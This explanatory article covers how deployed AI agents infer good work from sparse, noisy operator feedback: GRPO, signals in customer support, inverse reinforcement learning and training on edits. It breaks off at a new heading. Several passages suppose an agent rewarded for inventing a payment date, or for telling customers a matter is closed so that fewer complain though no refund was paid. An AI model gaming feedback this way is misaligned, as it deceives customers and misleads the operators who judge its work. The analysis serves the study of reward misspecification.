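# How deployed AI agents learn what good work is from imperfect operator feedback

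## What a deployed agent sees of its own performance

An AI agent is a language model that can search files, run programs, send messages or issue refunds as well as write text. It works through a task in several steps with little supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare reports. Before release, developers train the model on scored tasks. After release, its work is rarely scored. People use the work, change it, complain about it or say nothing, and anyone who wants the agent to improve on the job has to infer from these reactions which work was good.

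The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an agent, sets its work and reacts to the results; the end users or customers may be other people. *True quality* is how good a piece of work is by the standard the operator would endorse with full information. Usually nobody observes it, because that would mean rereading the case, checking every fact and waiting for the outcome. A *signal* is anything observable that carries information about true quality, such as an edit or a complaint. A *reward* is a number that the developer computes from one or more signals and that training adjusts the agent to increase. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

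Suppose an online appliance shop deploys an agent that handles 1,000 customer tickets a month. A ticket is one customer's problem from the first message to the last. The agent handles 700 tickets well, meaning that a reviewer who knew the shop's policies, the customer's history and the eventual result would approve the work. The other 300 have faults such as a wrong answer or a refund that the agent promised but nobody paid. These figures are invented, and nobody in a real shop would know them. The shop has to judge its agent from staff reviews of some drafts before they go out, surveys that a few customers fill in, and follow-up messages that a few send a week later.

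### How a reward changes a language model

A language model's policy is a set of probabilities over outputs. Given the same ticket, the model can write many replies, some more likely than others. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities towards replies that earned a higher reward. *ScRPO* (2025) describes one method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in four steps. The training program samples several outputs for one task, scores each one, compares each score with the rest of the group, and adjusts the model to make the better outputs more likely.

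The comparison produces a number called the *advantage*. If output i earns reward r_i, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. Suppose the support agent drafts four replies to a customer whose refund is late, and a checker gives one of them a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful draft gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so training makes the first likelier and the rest less likely. Had all four drafts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero. The model would learn nothing from that ticket, even if all four drafts were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out.

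This formula does not include the draft's true quality. If a draft that invented a payment date to calm the customer had received the reward of 1, the arithmetic would be the same, and the model would invent payment dates more often.

GRPO has two brakes. It limits how much credit a single update can earn by changing the probability of an output, and it charges the model for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point. The charge is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

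$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the ticket, o is a reply, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen copy. A reply that has become twice as likely as at the start contributes log 2, about 0.69, weighted by how often the model now writes it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The training program multiplies the divergence by a constant, β, and subtracts the result from the part of the objective that comes from the advantages. A large β keeps the model close to the frozen copy. This limits the damage a bad reward can do, but it slows good changes just as much, because the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved.

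Other methods also compare outputs, but without averaging. Some sample several outputs and train only on the one with the highest reward. Others use pairs of answers to the same request and raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In each case, a person or an automated system has to judge which output is better.

### One attempt and a busy judge

GRPO requires the agent to attempt the same task several times and every attempt to be scored. Both happen in training. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of agents under working conditions, describes what changes after release. Tasks arrive as the user's work produces them, the agent carries each one out once, and the user judges that one result and may then move on. With only one attempt in the group, the average reward equals that attempt's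 reward, so the advantage is zero whatever the user thought of the result. The trainer can instead compare the attempt with attempts at other tasks, but then a lazy answer to an easy question may get a higher advantage than a good answer to a hard one.

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes, past examples or written procedures that go into its later prompts. This also changes the policy and doesn't require a group of attempts, but the agent still needs a way to tell which experiences are worth keeping.

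Deployment also changes who judges the agent's work. A paid rater has guidelines and no other job to do, whereas a user who has to approve an agent's command is usually in the middle of something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of whole plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The article gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor placed one plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace these prompts, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't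 working on their own code. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit.

Being at work does not always make people worse judges, though. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 Airbnb support staff judged an AI system's suggested replies while serving customers, in about 11 cases a day each. Reviewers then checked whether those judgements were consistent with what the staff had sent. Agreement was 0.83 for choices between two suggested replies, against 0.64 for the older procedure of labelling logged and simulated cases offline. For whether a help article was relevant, it was 0.92 against 0.44. The staff had the case in front of them and had to answer it. A screen also prompted them for each judgement, whereas most reactions to a deployed agent are unprompted.

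### From paid raters to live use

For years, developers collected training rewards outside real use. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices. Automatic checks later replaced some of this work in mathematics and programming, where a program can test whether an answer matches the reference answer or whether code runs.

In 2025 several companies published methods that start from the reactions of actual users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, and argues that expert annotators often do not share users' goals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the messages users write next. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive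 Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the changes that Airbnb support staff made to AI-written case notes. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then described a system that trains an agent while people are using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing new versions of Cursor's coding model as often as every five hours. They train on real use because the person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer.

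Researchers disagree about how much such reactions are worth. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reported mixed results from learning on them, and noted that users' requests are often too vague for a model to satisfy at the first attempt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argued in response that the mixed results were partly due to how they were measured. On real conversations, revisions that used the feedback resolved the user's complaint 16% to 27% more often than revisions without it, but the AI judge that compared the two often failed to recognise the corrected answer. The earlier results are therefore weaker evidence against learning from user reactions than they seemed, at least where an AI judge did the scoring.

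### What comes back from a month of tickets

Some customer support vendors charge by results, so they have had to define what counts as one. Their definitions show how little an operator may know about whether an agent helped. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the rule for Fin, the support agent sold by the software company Intercom. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation, Intercom withdraws the resolution and the charge. Zendesk's rule, described in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, is somewhat stricter. For chat, Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires an AI check that the reply was relevant.

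Neither a timer nor a reopened conversation settles whether the work was good. A customer whose problem wasn't solved may telephone instead of writing back, and the chat system will have no record of the call. A good answer can also be mistaken for a bad one. In a thread evidueMaker started on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), one participant with about 2,000 conversations a month described auditing Fin's resolutions. Only a handful each month looked false, and in most of these Fin's answer had been sound but the customer had either not followed it or not liked it. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows why a returning customer is weak evidence of a bad answer.

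Ratings are more direct but much scarcer. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that surveys went out after 39% of conversations and customers answered 21% of them, so about 8% of conversations received a rating. Among conversations handled by human staff, those with a rating scored 13% higher on Fin's own AI measure than those without, which suggests that satisfied customers were more likely to answer. Fin found no such bias in conversations handled by its AI agent. Because Fin was promoting its AI measure as a replacement for surveys, the coverage figures deserve more trust than the comparison of scores.

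The table below lists these signals with others an agent may encounter. The shares come from different products, so they show rough scale and cannot be added up.

| Signal | Who produces it | How often | How late | An innocent reason why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Customer or other end user | About 8% of support conversations (Fin); a heart on about 0.1% of chatbot messages (Han and colleagues) | Seconds to days | The customer dislikes the refund policy, which the agent explained correctly |
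| Edit | Staff member or user who works with the draft | Only where somebody handles the draft | Minutes to hours | The edit reflects personal taste or the needs of one case (Wu and colleagues) |
| Correction in words | User, customer or staff member | 26.5% of user messages in a large set of ChatGPT conversations, counting added detail (Jin and colleagues) | Usually the next message | The person left something out of the first request |
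| Repeated request | User or customer | 4.8% of user messages in the same set | Usually the next message | The person wants a second version to choose from |
| Approval | User or staff member whom the agent has to ask | At every request for permission | Seconds to hours | Approving has become a habit |
| Override | User or staff member who rejects the agent's choice or takes over | 3% of permission requests, 39% of plans (Anthropic) | Seconds to hours | Priorities changed after the agent began |
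| Reopened ticket | Customer | Varies with the product and the channel | Hours to weeks | The answer was right and the customer disliked it |
| Later outcome | Business records, such as refunds paid or customers kept | Wherever the operator can link the record to the ticket | Days to months | Price, season or the product itself decided the result |
| Silence | Nobody; a timer records it | Most tickets, in the shop example | As long as the operator chooses to wait | The customer gave up, or found the answer elsewhere |

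Most of these are *implicit feedback*, behaviour that an observer can read as a rating though nobody meant it as one. They also differ in how much an agent can learn from them. A low rating provides only a judgement of the work, which Wang and colleagues call an evaluative signal. They call a signal directive when it also includes the remedy, as when a user writes that the agent should have checked the file first. Jin and colleagues found praise in 1.25% of user messages, about a twentieth of the share that refined or corrected something. An agent therefore receives far more information about how a reply fell short than about what made one good.

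The shop's agent faces four problems with feedback. First, feedback is rare. At the survey rates above, only about 80 of the 1,000 tickets would get a rating. Second, it comes late. Airbnb's standard customer survey can go out as much as 14 days after a case closes, and the shop's agent handles more than 450 further tickets in that time. Third, it can be wrong or contradictory, as when a customer marks down a correct refusal, or one supervisor deletes the apology that another always adds. Fourth, the agent influences the feedback it gets. A reply that ends by telling the customer that the matter is closed may bring in fewer complaints, even if nobody has sent the refund.

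## Inferring what operators want from what they do and specify

When a supervisor at the appliance shop shortens one of the agent's drafts to get a customer answered, her edit is also evidence about what she wants, because she could have left the draft alone. Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning* because it starts from behaviour and searches for aims that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to give machines something to aim for. The method infers the *value* of an outcome, meaning how much it is worth to the person, and a training program can then compute a reward from the inferred values.

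### Behaviour as a choice between options

Early work dealt with *demonstrations*, in which a person performs the task and the machine watches. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other things that people do. To interpret an act, their method needs a list of the options the person had and a rule that links each option to the result it would bring about. It then assumes that people choose better results more often, though not always:

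$$P(c \mid v) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, v(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, v(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here c is the person's choice, C is the list of options, ψ(c) is the result of choosing c, v gives the value of that result, and β is the person's assumed reliability. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and if β is large, the person picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the modest assumption that the person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best one available, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

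The formula is an *observation model*, an assumption about how likely each signal is, given what the operator wants. Bayes' rule turns it round:

$$P(v \mid c) \propto P(c \mid v)\, P(v)$$

When an operator acts, the aims that would have made that act likely become more probable, and the others less so. The table below adapts robotics examples from Jeon and colleagues to office work.

| Signal | The person's options | What the options lead to |
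|---|---|---|
| Edit | Leave the draft, or change it | The old text or the new one |
| Approval | Approve or reject | The agent's work, or the work the person expected |
| Override | Stop the agent or let it continue | The task as it stands, or the agent's finished plan |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | That way of doing it |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any work that fits the instruction |
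| Stated metric | Every metric the person might have written | What the agent does under that metric, in the situations its author had in mind |
| State of things | Every way things might have stood | The histories that could have led there |

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did compared with their expectations. An approval therefore suggests that the work was at least as good as the supervisor expected, which may not be very good. An agent that improves may also get no more approvals than before if the supervisor's expectations rise too.

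When a supervisor edits an agent's draft, the agent can infer that she preferred the new text to the old. It can also assume that she chose among all the changes she could have made, which makes the text she left alone evidence too. If she deleted an apology and kept a refund date, the agent would then infer that the date is correct. This is useful if she checked the date, but dangerous if she didn't, because the date may be wrong.

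Instructions work in a similar way. An agent told "Don't promise a delivery date" could comply by sending the customer nothing, but a supervisor who wanted that would have said so. The kind of feedback can also be informative. When a supervisor takes over a ticket instead of fixing the draft, this suggests that she thought the draft was beyond repair. In small simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early in learning, and that comparisons between two results became more useful later.

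The list of options the operator could choose from is usually a guess. If the chat window cuts off every reply after 500 characters, the operator could never have chosen a long reply, so a shortened draft isn't evidence that they prefer short replies. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list can make the inference worse.

### What two shortened drafts are worth

Suppose the shop's supervisor wants either brevity or completeness, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. She shortens a draft. Suppose also that the version she prefers, whichever it is, is worth 1 more to her than the other. If she wants brevity, the formula gives the probability of her edit as e^β/(e^β + 1). If she wants completeness, it gives 1/(e^β + 1). The first is e^β times the second, so after n such edits

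$$P(\text{brevity}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta n}}$$

With β = 1, one edit raises the agent's probability that the supervisor prefers brevity to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. With β = 3, one edit raises it to 95% and two to about 99.75%. The supervisor's edits are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from β, the agent's assumption about how reliably her edits reflect her preferences.

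Now suppose that β is really 1 but the agent assumes it is 3. A supervisor with β = 1 who wants completeness will still shorten about 27% of drafts, because she is in a hurry or a particular customer asked for one line. Among supervisors who have shortened two drafts, 12% want completeness. The agent puts the chance at 0.25%, almost fifty times too low, so it will change its style for every customer without asking her first. Overrating the operator's reliability makes the agent treat slips as instructions. This is worse than underrating it, which only means the agent needs more edits to reach the same confidence.

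In this example, a wrong β changes only the agent's confidence, and brevity remains the better guess as long as the supervisor shortens more drafts than she lengthens. When the agent combines different kinds of signal, a wrong β can also change which guess is better. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate signals, each with its own β. Suppose the supervisor has shortened one draft and approved three long ones, and treat each approval as a choice of the long version over a shorter one. With β = 1 for every signal, the agent is 88% sure that she wants completeness. If she approves mostly out of habit, so that β is 0.2 for approvals, the same record makes brevity the better guess, at 60%. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, which suggests that the lower β is often right for approvals.

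Multiplying also assumes that the signals are independent once the aim is known. Two edits made on the afternoon when the chat window was broken are one piece of evidence, and an agent that counts them as two becomes too sure of the aim.

The agent also cannot easily learn β from the edits. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes, notes that a change in the scale of the values can look the same as a change in the amount of noise. This is because the formula contains only the product of β and v. If one supervisor cares twice as much about length as another but is half as reliable, both make the same edits with the same frequency. So when two supervisors disagree, the shop cannot tell from their edits alone whose preference is stronger.

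### A stated metric as evidence

Operators also say what they want, often as a number to raise or lower, such as minutes per ticket. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a machine should treat such a metric as evidence about the aim. Whoever wrote the metric had certain situations in mind and chose a number that would lead to good work there. The observation model has the same shape as before:

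$$P(m \mid v, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[\,v(\xi) \mid m, M\,]\big)$$

where m is the metric, M stands for the situations its author had in mind, and ξ is what the machine does in them when it follows the metric. An author is likely to write a metric to the extent that it produces valuable behaviour in those situations. About any other situation, the metric may say very little.

In the example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her metric doesn't mention lava. If the shortest route crosses lava, a robot that takes the metric literally drives into it. A robot using inverse reward design instead considers several aims Alice might have, including one on which lava is harmless and one on which it is terrible. On dirt and grass, her metric produces a route that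 is equally good under both aims, so the metric gives the robot no evidence about which one is hers. The robot then plans for the worst aim that remains plausible and goes around the lava.

The full calculation is hard because the robot has to compare Alice's metric with every other metric she might have written and compute how it would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a shortcut. The robot computes how Alice's metric would make it behave in the original situations, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice. The more skilled the robot assumes she is at writing metrics, the larger β is.

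They tested the method on simulated grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. It kept the robot out of the lava far better than a literal reading of Alice's metric did. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, by sending the robot to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked when Alice's metric used those measurements directly. All methods did much worse when the metric used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, since the classifier could label lava as the target.

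The same problem could arise in the shop. Suppose the manager tells the agent to minimise the time to close a ticket when the agent can only answer delivery questions. Later the agent gains the power to issue refunds, and an instant refund closes almost any ticket. The manager would have written the same metric whether or not they minded about the money, so it is no evidence that they welcome instant refunds. A cautious agent would pass unusual refunds to a person.

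Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer. Their model also treats the designer's mistakes as random, whereas a manager who always forgets about costs makes the same mistake in every metric. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers some help to an operator with many kinds of work. The designer writes a separate metric for each situation, and the machine combines them as independent evidence about one aim. For example, a manager could write one metric for delivery questions and another for refunds. The two metrics are still not independent evidence if the manager forgets costs in both.

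### Preferences in the way people have arranged things

Some preferences are so ordinary that nobody states them or acts on them while the agent is watching. A visitor who finds a house of cards on a table knows not to knock it down, because somebody must have taken trouble to build it (AIhub, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, 2021). *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm.

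In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot sees that the vase is intact, even though Alice has been moving about the room for some time. For each set of preferences she might have, the algorithm simulates her past behaviour and calculates how likely it was to leave the room in its current state. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have walked through it at some point. An intact vase is therefore much more likely if she wants it intact, so the robot goes around it.

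A rule against changing anything would also save the vase, but it would block useful changes too. In another test, Alice had already put one new battery in a toy train, which needed another to keep running. The robot's instructions mentioned only the door. With two methods that penalise side effects, the robot left the battery alone. With the new algorithm, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the battery.

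The inference depends on whether people could have changed things. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase away from any route that Alice would have taken, its survival was no longer evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. Suppose the shop's agent has to delete old files and finds a folder that has survived 24 monthly clear-outs. If the staff didn't care about the folder, and each clear-out had a 10% chance of removing it, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. If they wanted it, it would certainly have survived. Starting from even odds, the agent should be about 93% confident that they want it. If the clear-outs never covered that part of the disk, the folder would have survived either way, and the agent's confidence should stay at 50%.

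The results also depended on how long a past the algorithm assumed. It learned little when it assumed too short a history. Assuming too long a history still let it learn what to leave alone but made it worse at finding tasks to do, because somebody who has picked only two apples in 100 steps presumably doesn't want apples much. All these tests used tiny worlds, and the robot had a complete model of how each one worked.

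An office also contains things that nobody wants. The shop may have 300 unanswered messages only because the staff had no time for them. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of a messy room, from which their algorithm would not learn that the room's owner likes tidiness. If she then asks the robot to clean, the inferred preference conflicts with the stated one. They combined the two preferences in a weighted sum, but thought that the robot should ideally ask her.

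### Can behaviour separate aims from errors?

Every method so far assumes something about how people's acts follow from their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot learn this assumption from behaviour, however much it observes. They describe a person by two unknowns, her wants and a *planner* that turns them into acts and contains all her biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the acts. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants.

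The supervisor's edits, for example, could mean that she wants brevity and pursues it sensibly, or that she wants completeness and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. In the formula for reward-rational choice, reversing the signs of both β and v leaves their product unchanged, so both accounts predict every edit equally well. Watching her at other tasks doesn't help, because the reversed account fits those too. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, without an assumption about the planner, whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible set of wants.

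When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed account needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd accounts are even simpler, such as that the supervisor wants nothing and just acts as she does, or that she always wants whatever she is doing at that moment. A realistic account, on which she wants clear replies but cuts too much when she is tired, is probably longer because it has to specify how large the effect of tiredness is. This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

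The argument is sound, but operators can tolerate its conclusion. Nobody seriously believes that the supervisor wants the reverse of everything she does, and a developer can rule that out by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. Less extreme cases are harder in practice. A supervisor who approves almost every draft may be satisfied, or she may not be reading them, and more approvals will not show which is true.

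Planting a bad draft would help, because the shop already knows what she ought to do with it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) applies the same principle more widely. A model learns how behaviour follows from aims by studying cases where the aims are already known. The shop could use tickets for which the manager has carefully worked out the right answer, together with what the supervisors did with the agent's drafts.

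### How wrong the observation model can be

Any assumption a developer makes about people may be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes would still leave the inferred aims ranking all possible policies correctly, given unlimited data. A wrong β does not affect this ranking, which agrees with the brevity example. The ranking can be wrong if the developer is mistaken about what the person's actions lead to, or about the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a later result counts than an immediate one. If the model assumes that people always choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong.

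They assumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give nearly correct aims. Two years later, Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even an arbitrarily small error in the rate can make the inferred aims almost unrelated to the real ones.

The reason is that many different sets of values produce the same behaviour. Imagine adding to the values a deposit Φ(s), which the person receives on entering a situation s and pays back with interest on leaving it. If the interest matches her discount rate γ, the deposits cancel and she behaves as before. An agent that assumes γ therefore can't tell whether the deposits are there. Suppose that her real rate is γ′. The deposits then add up to

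$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma'^{\,t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma'^{\,t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

where s_t is the situation at step t. Nothing the agent does can change the starting term, −Φ(s₀). The remainder disappears only if γ and γ′ are equal. Otherwise it depends on which situations the agent brings about, and since Φ can be as large as one likes, a tiny difference between the rates can outweigh everything the person actually wants.

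This result matters when an agent infers how the shop weighs a quick closure today against keeping a customer next year. It doesn't apply to a single choice between a long and a short draft, because that choice has no later steps. But an agent's mistakes about what people expect their actions to do can matter even in a single choice. Suppose the supervisor deletes a sentence about the warranty because she wrongly believes that the website shows it beside every reply. An agent that assumes she knows the website doesn't show it will conclude that the shop doesn't mind whether customers learn about their warranty.

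These theorems cover worst cases, not how often they arise. *Human irrationality* (2021) measured the damage in simulations of people with various known biases. A robot that knew a person's bias could still learn her preferences, and some biases even made them easier to infer. A robot that assumed the standard formula with β = 10 did much worse, and the loss was far larger than the differences between biases. For instance, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't see the larger one beyond it, and that robot concludes that she doesn't value the larger one. Similarly, a supervisor who hands out vouchers to get through her queue could teach an agent that vouchers cost the shop nothing.

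Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that someone could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. Under further assumptions, though, the error in the inferred aims grows at most in proportion to the error in the observation model, so it is worth improving the model of people. They checked this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate reply that one of the assumptions is hard to interpret and may not hold in ordinary cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two sets of values, because two sets of small values can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The objection weakens the guarantee but not the experiments, which still give some reason to expect better models of people to help in practice.

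Skalse and Abate suggest ways of reducing the risk, such as ruling out implausible aims in advance, adding other kinds of data, and using policies that allow for a mistaken reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments lets the inferred aims carry over to new ones, even if the aims remain partly unknown. This addresses the problem of many values fitting one setting, but not the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because their reversed supervisor would be reversed in every environment.

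Operators also change with experience. A supervisor in her first week with an agent may accept drafts that she would reject a month later, when she knows its usual mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone still learning the task. The paper proves guarantees for some methods when the person's choices improve in specified ways, and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. It may therefore make sense to use a lower β for the first weeks of edits than for later ones.

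### Language models as interpreters

In the robot experiments, researchers listed the possible aims by hand and calculated how likely each act was under each aim. Nobody can do this for everything a supervisor might want from a customer reply. Since 2025, several groups have used language models for part of this work. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model proposes what a person might prefer and estimates how likely each of the person's actions would be under each proposal. An explicit calculation then updates the probability of each proposal. The tests used a person choosing between restaurants, some of them closed, and compared the method with an exact Bayesian calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is, given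 a person's goals and beliefs. Beliefs would matter in the warranty case, where the supervisor was wrong about the website.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) comes closer to office work. Its agent keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, with a probability for each, and revises the list during a conversation. One entry for the shop might be that the supervisor wants short replies because most customers read them on a phone. From that goal, the agent could infer that she would probably also dislike a wide table, which it couldn't infer from a preference for fewer words alone.

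Language models may also supply some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. They learn from a great deal of writing in which people explain one another's wishes and mistakes, so they can guess that a supervisor cut a paragraph because she was busy. But these guesses reflect people in general, and one shop's supervisor may be unusual. The model's estimate of how reliably people act on their wishes also replaces β. If that estimate is too high, two edits will again lead to near certainty about what the supervisor wants.

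*AdaptArena* (2026) tests whole web agents by giving them a vague request and a record of the user's past behaviour, from which they have to infer an unstated preference. The best agent succeeded on 15.62% of tasks, while agents that received the preference directly succeeded on 82.92%. Some agents inferred the right preference and then made a mistake on the website, but the size of the gap suggests that inferring the preference was the main obstacle. The agent also has to find the most relevant episode in the user's history before it can infer anything, which makes the test harder. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) notes that earlier work on agents that use tools had not tested whether they could infer an unstated preference from what a user did with different tools. Evidence of an operator's preferences is often spread across tools in this way,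 for example in an edited email and a rejected refund.

An agent may also remember the relevant evidence but fail to use it. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) describes an agent whose user likes spicy food and has just had a tooth out. A good assistant would suggest something soft. The agent could recall the extraction when asked, but did not take it into account when choosing food.

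## Learning from edits, corrections and follow-up messages

Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way, and the supervisor writes back, "You should have checked the payment record first." The supervisor's message implies that the reply was bad and says what the agent should have done. Wang and colleagues call these the evaluative and directive parts in their work on OpenClaw-RL. For the agent to improve, either a training program has to use both parts to change the model's probabilities or, if the weights stay fixed, the agent has to turn them into notes that it will use next time.

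An experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* estimates how much each part of the feedback helps. A language model planted faults in sound answers to hard questions about software, mathematics and logic, for instance by swapping a cause and its effect. The same model and a smaller one then tried to repair the answers, with or without a comment from a simulated user. For the larger model, a comment that said only that the answer was wrong raised the share of repaired faults by 3.4 percentage points. Naming the problem raised it by 6.3 points, and explaining the remedy by 9.3. For the smaller model, the gains were 10.3, 16.7 and 31.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the directive part, which helped the smaller model more.

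### Three ways to train on an edit

An edit also has both parts, since it shows that the draft fell short and supplies a better text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training on edits. The examples in the last column come from the shop.

| Use of the edit | What training does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| As a model answer | Makes the edited text more likely | The supervisor corrected the date but missed a wrong warranty period, so the agent learns the wrong period |
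| As a comparison | Makes the edited text more likely relative to the draft | The edited text is better than the draft but may still be poor |
| As a cost | Counts the changes and favours drafts that need fewer | Correcting a refund from £500 to £50 costs less than rewriting the greeting |

The missed warranty period affects the comparison less, because the wrong sentence is in both texts and its effects largely cancel. The edit cost is the only one of the three that leaves out the content of the new text. Misra and colleagues prove that the methods have different strengths, depending on the user, the data and the model.

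Their proofs need an observation model for editing. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives draft y for task x turns it into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy would write the short version four times as often as the long one, the equation requires users to turn long into short four times as readily as the reverse. Users must also have some chance of producing the best possible text from any draft. Real editing can easily break the first condition, because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes ten minutes. A supervisor who wants complete replies may still shorten far more drafts than she lengthens, and a program that relied on the equation would wrongly infer that she prefers short ones.

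Since nobody knows in advance which method will suit a given user, Misra and colleagues train one policy with each, plus one that combines the first two, and choose among them during use. For each new task t, the program picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where C is the total cost of the edits to that policy's drafts so far, N is how often the program has used it, and α sets how much the program explores. Suppose that α is 10 and that, by task 100, one policy has needed 20 changes per draft over 80 drafts and another 24 changes over 10 drafts. Their values are about 17.6 and 17.2, so the program gives the second policy another try. With simulated users on two writing tasks, this mixture beat the policies that learned from a single kind of feedback. It also adapted when the users it met differed from those in the training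 data.

### Preferences stored as notes

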